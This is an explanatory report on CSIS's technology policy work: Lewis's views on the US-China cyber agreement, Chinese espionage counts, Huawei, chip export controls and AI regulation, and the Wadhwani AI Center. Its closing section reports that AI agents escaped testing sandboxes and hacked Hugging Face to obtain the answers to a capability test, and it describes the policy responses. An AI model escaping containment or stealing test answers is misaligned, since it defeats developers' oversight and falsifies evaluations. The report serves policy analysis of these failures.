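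The agreement more likely eroded over two or three years than collapsed within months, unless Lewis is relying on intrusions that came to light later. Segal wrote in November 2017 that security companies had been reporting a significant decrease in commercial hacking until the month before. At that month's dialogue, the American side gave a mild warning about "backsliding". In July 2018 Lewis himself said of the agreement that "most people think it's holding", as Mitchell (2018) reported in *CSIS' Lewis*. Four months later Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was well beyond the agreement's bounds, according to The Washington Times (2018). The program's own survey of espionage cases shows a sharp dip after the agreement that reversed within a year, but it averages only about ten cases a year, so a few more or fewer can look like a large change.

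Lewis has also changed his mind about whether such deals are worth making. In a 2021 comment to the Commerce Department, which CSIS published as *Risks in the Semiconductor Manufacturing and Advanced Packaging Supply Chain*, he wrote that China was unlikely to observe any trade or cybersecurity agreement without strong verification and multilateral support, so none was worth pursuing for the time being. His 2026 proposal to turn the 2015 pledge into a UN norm would provide multilateral support but not verification.

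### The survey of Chinese espionage

The program compiled its lists of Chinese operations partly in response to arguments like those in the dialogue. In *Cyber Incidents Attributed to China*, Lewis explains that Chinese colleagues often said there was no evidence against their country, so CSIS gathered some from the public record.

CSIS's *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* is broader, covering publicly reported espionage of all kinds. It leaves out spying on other countries and on American companies in China, attempts to smuggle controlled goods, and more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits. The 2022 version listed 152 cases, and the updated version lists 224. Of the cases where the actor and intent could be identified, 49 percent directly involved Chinese military or government employees, 41 percent involved private Chinese citizens, and 10 percent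 involved people who were not Chinese, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited. Hacking accounted for 46 percent of cases. Commercial technology was the target in 54 percent, military technology in 29 percent, and civilian agencies or politicians in 17 percent.

The survey says that Chinese spying has become more strategic and less commercial under Xi. The shares cannot show this, because they cover the whole period since 2000. The total cannot show that spying has increased either, because the survey has the same weakness as the program's list of cyber incidents. It reports that 69 percent of the incidents came to light after Xi took office, but that number also depends on how many cases the Justice Department decides to bring. The survey also says that a rise may reflect more reporting, and that the US government became more willing to name China towards the end of George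 W. Bush's presidency.

The list also contains plain errors. A theft of Space Shuttle data from NASA networks appears in the same words under both April 2005 and April 2006, and intrusions at 23 gas pipeline companies appear under both June 2012 and February 2013. The list also includes a 2015 attack that flooded the software site GitHub with traffic, although that was not espionage.

The Cato Institute's *How Much of a Threat Is Espionage by Chinese Immigrants* used a different counting rule and got a very different result. Of the 1,485 people it counted as convicted of espionage and related offenses on American soil between 1990 and 2019, 184 came from China. Cato left out people who hacked from abroad, who make up a large part of the CSIS list, and it sorted spies by country of origin, not by the country they served. Its figures therefore do not refute the CSIS claim that China's operations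 far outnumber any other country's. But Cato also estimates that about one in 404,000 people born in China committed espionage in the United States in a given year, which suggests that the risk from any individual is small. According to the CSIS survey, Chinese nationality predicts espionage while Chinese ethnicity does not, but a list of cases cannot establish either point without figures for the populations the spies came from.

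### Huawei and 5G

Lewis worried that the Chinese government subsidized Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecom equipment, for strategic reasons. In CSIS's *5G* (2019) he mentions a rumor that Huawei had offered Italy a discount of more than 80 percent. Prices like that would drive competitors out of the market and give Chinese intelligence access to networks around the world.

The article responded to reports that Britain would let Huawei into part of its 5G network. A mobile network has an edge, where phones connect by radio to a base station, and a core, where powerful routers direct the traffic. A spy would prefer access to the core, and Britain planned to keep Huawei out of it and away from sensitive sites such as military bases, while still buying the company's antennas. Lewis judged it "not proven" that this would reduce the risk, because 5G would connect cars and medical equipment as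 well as phones, and even the edge would offer opportunities for mischief.

By March 2020 Lewis was more definite, telling a Senate committee in *5G Supply Chain Security* (2020) that only a full ban would eliminate the risk. American and Australian agencies did not believe that confining Huawei to the edge of the network would work, while Britain and some American technology companies did. Lewis called the dispute moot because some allies were going to choose partial bans whatever Washington said, and he wanted the United States to help them implement them well. He thought threatening to cut off intelligence sharing would backfire. Germany was in a particularly awkward position because China had threatened to retaliate against its car exports. In *Issue the Executive Order*, Lewis also asked for research on how to communicate securely over foreign networks that already contain Huawei equipment.

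Lewis did not think the United States was losing a 5G race with China. About 50 American cities had 5G at the time, against 57 in China, and he argued that what people built on the networks would matter more than the number of cell towers. He also expected telecom networks to shift within three to ten years towards software and interchangeable parts, which would favor American and Japanese suppliers. Until then, he wanted Washington to support research at Nokia and Ericsson, Huawei's European rivals.

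In July 2020 Britain decided to ban Huawei's equipment fully rather than partially, because new American restrictions on the company's chip supply had made the equipment harder to trust. Years of argument about spying had not persuaded Britain to do so.

### What China's chip industry lacked

Lewis's main work on chips is *Learning the Superior Techniques of the Barbarians* (2019), which he summarized in CSIS's *China's Pursuit of Semiconductor Independence*. At the time, factories in China made 16 percent of the chips the country used, and foreign-owned factories made about half of those. The Chinese government wanted to reach 40 percent by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025, and planned to invest $118 billion over five years. Lewis was skeptical because earlier rounds of spending had produced little and he thought Chinese companies lacked experience and know-how more than equipment.

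A year later, in March 2020, he told the Senate that China could not make the machines that make chips, and that the United States should work with Japan and Europe to restrict their sale. Khan and Flynn (2020) made the same case in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, arguing that China would find it nearly impossible to run advanced factories without machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. This is compatible with the 2019 diagnosis. While China could buy the machines, a lack of skill held it back, and losing access to them would add a second obstacle.

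Lewis returned to the subject in *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China* (May 2020) and in his 2021 comment to the Commerce Department. In the comment, he advised letting American companies keep selling China older, mass-produced chips, because the sales carried little risk and the companies needed the revenue. He advised denying China the most advanced manufacturing equipment and the chips needed for 5G networks. American companies had about half of the world market for that equipment and Japanese companies a quarter, and China had become the largest customer. A ban would therefore cost the suppliers money for research, and Lewis wanted the government to make up the loss with subsidies, training and joint research with allies. He expected China to need about a decade to build its own industry.

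In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted both advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Lewis then wrote *The End of Export Controls* for CSIS, supporting the equipment controls, which he said had set China back years, but opposing the chip restrictions. He argued that after Washington tightened controls on satellites, European companies developed their own components and American suppliers permanently lost business. He also argued that limits on encryption software, which he had helped loosen while in government, were giving foreign companies the market until Washington lifted them in 1999. He expected chip bans to push China into replacing American products in the same way, and recommended selling China chips but not the technology to make them.

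This contradicts his 2021 comment, which advised that American decisions about chip sales were irrelevant to China's plans because it would build an industry either way. Now he was saying that the bans had accelerated those plans. His distinction between chips and equipment also needs more defense than he gives it. If a ban on chips encourages China to make its own, a ban on equipment should do the same. The best answer is in the 2021 comment, which describes the most advanced equipment as at the cutting edge of physics, with few alternative suppliers. On that view, China has just as much reason to replace the equipment but will take much longer.

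### Chinese chip production since the controls

By November 2025, China was making half of the chips it used, up from 13.5 percent in 2013, according to Caixin Global's *China's Chip Strategy for the AI Era* (2025). If that figure is comparable with the one Lewis gave in 2019, the share has roughly tripled since then but is still well short of the 70 percent target. Quality has improved too. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* calls the 7-nanometer chip in Huawei's Mate 60 phone a legitimate breakthrough. The first Trump administration had tried to stop Huawei and its chipmaker, SMIC, at 10 nanometers, a less advanced level. Lewis's doubts in 2019 about another round of state spending now look too strong.

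It is less clear whether the controls sped China up. Caixin Global says American pressure, especially since 2018, set off rapid growth among China's makers of chip equipment and materials. But it also says these sectors have grown by more than 20 percent a year since the late 2000s, long before the pressure began. That earlier growth fits what Lewis wrote in 2021 better than what he wrote later. It also means China has been making progress on equipment, the part of the industry where he expected controls to work best.

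His advice on equipment has held up better than his advice on chips for AI. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* finds that the restrictions have limited China's access to machines essential for the next generation of chips. In *The End of Export Controls*, Lewis dismissed fears about China using advanced chips for AI as a misunderstanding of the technology. Yet Caixin reports that China's large AI models still depend heavily on American chips, so restricting those chips puts pressure on Chinese developers. He was right about the cost to American companies. *Balancing the Ledger* warns that they are losing market share in China, and with it the revenue that pays for new technology.

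### The September 2026 summit

Lewis expected little from the meeting between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi in Washington in September 2026. In *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), which CEPA published shortly beforehand, he said of the summit as a whole that no one expected big breakthroughs and that each side would press for concessions while making as few as possible. He also said that none of China's earlier commitments had achieved much. His colleague Kevin Allison predicted that talks on AI would produce, at best, a working group, a hotline or a framework for later talks, because Beijing's overriding concern was to protect the Communist Party.

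After the summit, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This is close to the best outcome Allison thought possible. It does not contradict Lewis, since an agreement to talk is hardly a breakthrough.

Washington also seems less willing to use the kind of pressure that preceded the 2015 agreement. In December 2025 the administration paused plans to sanction China over Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that may have exposed nearly every American's phone data. Officials feared that sanctions would endanger a trade deal, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

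An incident channel can be useful even when relations are poor. After the 2015 agreement, the two governments took almost nine months to set up a shared email address for cyber incidents, and critics mocked them for it. Chinese participants in the CSIS–CICIR dialogue said the address had been used to handle more than 2,000 incidents by January 2017, mainly counterfeit sites, website vulnerabilities and networks of hijacked computers.

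## AI policy work and the Wadhwani AI Center

Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, joined Lewis's program in April 2022 to direct a new AI Governance Project. He was a prominent defender of the chip restrictions that Lewis opposed, and that October he wrote a detailed case for them. Six months later he became the founding director of what is now the Wadhwani AI Center, which leads AI research at CSIS. The Strategic Technologies Program still writes about AI, mainly where it involves chips, data centers and security.

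### AI research before the center

In March 2018 the program, then called the Technology Policy Program, launched CSIS's *A National Machine Intelligence Strategy for the United States* (2018), which used "machine intelligence" to mean AI. Crumpler, Kinnucan and colleagues wanted one national strategy to cover research, industrial specialization and the technology's social effects, because other countries were already making such plans. Three of the four listed authors worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that does much of its business with the US government and stood to gain from a larger federal AI effort. The firm also paid for the report, according to Defense One's *Needed* (2018).

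The authors thought the "apocalyptic warnings" of some technologists were overblown, but they did not dismiss the problem of controlling AI. They asked the government to lead in developing standards for safety, ethics and control, and to work with companies on testing and certifying AI systems (quoted in AIwire, 2018).

CSIS (2022) announced the AI Governance Project four years later. Allen came from the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where he oversaw the military's AI strategy and developed rules for AI ethics. He was also a senior fellow in the program, under Lewis.

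### Lewis on regulating AI

Lewis is much more hostile to AI rules than the 2018 report was. In CSIS's *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence*, written after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, he argues that governments are regulating predicted harm instead of actual harm. Innovation depends on risk-taking, and he thinks officials underestimate how easily they can stifle it. Compliance costs fall hardest on small, new companies, and some large AI companies may want regulation for that reason. He wants governments to focus on speeding up innovation and sharing its gains fairly.

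Lewis's main evidence is Europe, where he blames EU digital regulation since the 1990s for slow growth in France and Germany. He says their economies grew at a quarter of the American and Chinese rates. But Bill Whyman, another member of the program, points out in CSIS's *AI Regulation is Coming* that Chinese authorities must review algorithms in advance. China's example therefore suggests that heavy regulation and fast growth can go together.

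Lewis dismisses the idea that AI could wipe out humanity as "nonsense with no basis in fact" in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He compares it to past predictions of famine and overpopulation, and argues that nuclear weapons are the only technology ever built that could cause such a catastrophe. Elsewhere he likens fears about AI to the seventeenth-century belief in witches, which many educated people shared. Most of his argument is about why people believe in the danger. He assumes they are wrong, but failed forecasts about food supplies are little evidence of what software can do.

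Whyman took a more neutral view, setting out ten issues that any AI regulation would have to address. He set aside artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities, because he considered it distant and hard to forecast. He expected a patchwork of agency rules and executive orders, with no broad national law for several years. He thought a major law from a large state was possible but less likely. States have since been more active than his forecast suggested. Illinois now requires outside audits of leading AI labs, a measure that the center's current director, Aalok Mehta, covered in July 2026 on *The AI Policy Podcast*.

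Since giving up the directorship, Lewis has written mostly about cybersecurity for CSIS, as the publications on its *James Andrew Lewis* page show. Among them, AI appears mainly in *Experts React* (2025), a joint commentary on the Trump administration's AI plan.

### The October 2022 chip rules

In early September 2022 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, and its rival AMD disclosed that the US government had stopped them from selling their best AI chips to China. Critics said this would backfire by sending Nvidia's customers to Chinese chip designers, which had been unable to compete with Nvidia because they had too few customers to pay for improvements.

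Allen thought this reasoning sound, provided that chips were all Washington meant to block. On October 7 the Biden administration published much wider rules. Within about a week he had written CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, with funding from Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. He argued that the rules cut supply at four "chokepoints", stages of production where American companies dominate:

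1. **AI chips.** Sellers need a license for any chip that performs at least 300 trillion operations per second and also exchanges data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Officials presume that they will refuse, so the license requirement amounts to a ban. The speed of the connection matters because data centers link thousands of chips to train large AI models, while a game console uses a powerful chip on its own.
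2. **Design software.** Three companies based in the United States dominate the software that engineers use to lay out billions of transistors. Chinese designers could pirate it, so the rules also forbid factories anywhere in the world to make advanced AI chips for them if the factories rely on American technology, as all advanced ones do.
3. **Chipmaking equipment.** China may not buy American machines for making processors at about 16 nanometers or better, or for advanced memory chips. Where a Chinese factory already works at that level, as SMIC's 14-nanometer line did, the rules also block some older equipment. Such factories need constant visits and spare parts from their American suppliers.
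4. **Equipment components.** If China tries to build its own machines, it cannot buy American parts for them.

Each restriction blocks a way around the previous one. A country that cannot buy AI chips can design its own, and if foreign factories refuse to make them, it can try to make them at home. That requires machines, which in turn require parts. Allen considered the chokepoint on parts the most durable, because China would have to reproduce seven decades of American work. CSIS colleagues outside his project adopted the same four-part interpretation in their own study of the rules.

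The rules cover all of China, including American companies' data centers there. Allen defended this scope by citing a case from 2015, when the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its best processors to a Chinese military university, but the university kept getting them through shell companies. In CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, he added that Georgetown University researchers had examined 21,088 Chinese military contracts from 2020 and found that every order for AI chips specified an American product.

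In his first report, Allen wrote that Washington was "strangling with an intent to kill" large parts of China's technology industry. In the later article, he rejected the charge that Washington was "decoupling" the two economies, because the rules affected only advanced versions of niche products. Both descriptions fit the text of the rules, but a Chinese official would probably find the first more convincing.

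### Lost sales, smuggling and self-reliance

Critics still object on commercial grounds. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, accepts that American companies should not sell advanced AI to China's military, but calls cutting them off from the entire Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease" (ITIF, 2025). Allen had suggested in 2022 that the $52.7 billion in the CHIPS and Science Act might partly make up for lost revenue, but much of that money is for building factories, which Nvidia does not have.

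Nvidia also found a legal way to keep selling. A chip needed a license only if it exceeded both limits, so a designer could comply by lowering one of them. In a March 2025 follow-up, Allen acknowledged that the controls had missed some of their goals (CSIS, 2025). Nvidia had sold China slightly weaker chips that the Commerce Department judged nearly as good for training AI models. Washington extended the controls to many more chips and machines in October 2023.

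Allen had foreseen chip smuggling. The 2022 rules did not apply to Chinese-owned data centers in countries such as India, and he described how a Chinese cloud company could buy 10 percent more chips than it needed at dozens of foreign sites and send the surplus home. He also warned that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, had received new funding mainly for unrelated duties. Export Compliance Daily's *With New Controls, Job of BIS Growing 'Exponentially' Harder* (2022) took its headline from that warning. Elly Rostoum, Lewis's colleague at CEPA, says chips do reach Chinese companies through countries such as the United Arab Emirates. In November 2026 members of Congress were asking whether officials had mishandled an investigation into diverted chips in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules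 as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

Rostoum also argues that the controls have sped up Chinese innovation and provoked retaliation, including limits on exports of rare earth metals. Allen answers that China had already chosen self-reliance. Its *Made in China 2025* plan, from May 2015, aimed to replace imported chips in key industries, so the controls cannot have created that ambition. But Chinese companies seem to have been slow to follow the plan, since by Allen's own figures Nvidia still had 95 percent of China's AI chip sales in 2022. A ban could push them toward domestic suppliers in a way the plan had not.

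So far China has not caught up. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that China's best AI chips were falling further behind America's, largely because of the controls. But Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* reports that Chinese companies have advanced in older types of chips and in the fast memory that AI needs, and that the startup Zhipu AI has trained a model on domestic chips. Chinese companies still depend on foreign lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Huawei reportedly expects to make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year.

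### The controls in late 2026

The Trump administration has reopened part of the chip trade with China. It stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. On January 13, 2026, BIS formally allowed exports of the more powerful H200 and comparable chips, as IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains. Officials decide case by case, and any sales carry a 25 percent export tax. The Washington Times reported that no sales had gone through by May, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that China's own policy was preventing them.

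Washington has meanwhile tightened another part of the controls with a Commerce Department rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. The rule was issued on November 16 and took effect three days later. The Select Committee on the CCP says in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the practice had gone on for years. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. Allen was right to worry about data centers outside China, although a company that can rent computing power abroad doesn't need to smuggle the chips into China.

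Congress may go further. In July lawmakers moved to add three chip-control measures to the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach them (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The main measure would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Exports of the H200, which is a generation older, would still be decided case by case.

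### Allen and Lewis compared

Both men support the U.S. controls on chipmaking equipment. Japan and the Netherlands announced similar limits in March 2023, and Allen estimates that the three countries account for nearly 90 percent of world sales of the equipment.

Allen and Lewis draw opposite lessons from similar failures of chip controls. Allen concluded from the Intel case that a ban has to cover the whole country. In CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, Lewis recalls an attempt in the early 2000s to keep fast processors from China, when officials talked of holding the country "two generations behind". He concluded that such bans do not work, because companies make chips by the billion and buyers can substitute older ones, and that they only encourage China to build its own industry.

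They also disagree about how much the best chips matter. Allen's article borrows the slogan "No chip, no AI" from a 2018 report by Tsinghua University in Beijing. Writing for CEPA, Lewis argues that AI has no chokepoint because a country with weaker processors can combine more of them or write better software. He regards AI as a software tool rather than a weapon, and expects the countries that adopt it best to benefit most. Lewis treats warnings of catastrophic AI risk as hysteria, while Allen cites the May 2023 statement by AI leaders that ranked the risks of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and argues that Chinese dominance would make those risks harder to manage.

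Allen has the more consistent position. If the equipment controls work as well as Lewis says, China cannot easily act on the incentive a chip ban creates. Lewis is right that workarounds exist, but combining thousands of weaker chips takes more money and electricity, so a ban can slow China without stopping it. The H200 decision brought American policy closer to Lewis's advice, but the result has been disappointing. He wrote that Chinese manufacturers would still prefer American chips, yet months after the ban ended, Beijing's policy was holding up sales. He could fairly reply that Beijing had learned from years of American restrictions not to rely on American chips.

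### How the center separated from the program

On April 3, 2023, CSIS launched the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies with a $5 million commitment from Romesh Wadhwani, a software entrepreneur and CSIS trustee (CSIS, 2023). It made Allen director and asked him to hire the staff. The center's original remit also included biotechnology, advanced computing and semiconductors.

The separation was gradual. USCC's *Gregory C. Allen*, a biography Allen supplied for congressional testimony that month, lists him as both the center's director and a senior fellow in Lewis's program. The center soon gained its own public profile. In June 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, launched his plan for AI legislation at a CSIS event. By December The Wire China (2023) was calling Allen one of Washington's most influential analysts of chip controls.

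The center and the program are now both in the Economic Security and Technology Department. On November 4, 2025, CSIS (2025) announced Mehta as the center's director. He had led responsible AI policy work at Google, overseen domestic policy at OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT, and worked on technology policy at the White House and the Federal Communications Commission.

Allen stayed for a few months as a senior adviser, the title he used in his December 2 Senate testimony, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen, 2025). He announced his departure from CSIS in the center's podcast episode *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*, which is dated April 16, 2026, on Play Podcasts' *The AI Policy Podcast* page. Mehta succeeded him as host.

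### The program and the center today

CSIS's January 2025 agenda for the program under Pearl lists data centers, telecommunications, cybersecurity, space commerce, digital assets and quantum computing, but not AI. According to CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* page, the center covers AI policy, including national security, economic competition and international governance. Mehta's appointment added the effects of AI on jobs to the center's work.

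In practice, the Strategic Technologies Program and the Wadhwani AI Center cover overlapping subjects. The program's *Strategic Technologies Blog* published posts in autumn 2025 on AI that runs on local devices and on the security of national laboratories' partnerships with AI companies. The ten newest items on the program's page, from October 26 to November 20, 2026, include an event on the shortage of memory chips and commentaries on the Nvidia scandal and on deepfakes in elections. Three others are about antitrust policy, and the rest cover subjects such as cryptocurrency theft and Ukraine's access to Starlink satellites.

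None of those ten titles is about loss of control, in which AI systems act outside their developers' control, but the center has written about the subject since its first year. Michael Frank's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* came out on July 10, 2023, as part of a program that also covered chip supply chains and the G7. In early 2026, Allen interviewed two contributors to an international review of AI risks for CSIS's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report*. These were exceptions, as the center's work was mostly about competition, regulation and defense.

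Loss of control over AI became a regular subject of the podcast in the summer of 2026. Of ten episodes between July 9 and September 3, four have titles about AI agents that hacked other systems or escaped containment, and a fifth is partly about OpenAI pausing some of its training. Titles are a crude measure of coverage, and a news podcast's topics depend on what is in the news.

The first of these incidents became public on July 16, when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models were responsible. They had escaped from a sandbox (an isolated testing environment), reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to a test of their hacking ability. Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute reported similar incidents, according to CSIS's *AI Agent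 Containment Failures* (2026), which announced an August 24 event held by the center and the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI).

Pearl joined the event's panel, which the center released as the CSIS podcast *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures*. The program's experience was relevant because a break-in to a company's network by an AI agent is also a cybersecurity incident. The panel discussed gaps in incident reporting, help for defenders, and who should be liable for crimes that AI agents commit. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI (2026) said that voluntary reports from AI companies had proved insufficient and called for mandatory reporting, with powers to investigate serious cases.

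Mehta published his own recommendations the same day. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Out of Bounds*, he favors enforceable containment standards and mandatory reporting of breaches during testing. Lewis had objected to AI rules that address hypothetical harm, but that objection would be hard to apply to a rule for reporting break-ins that have already happened.
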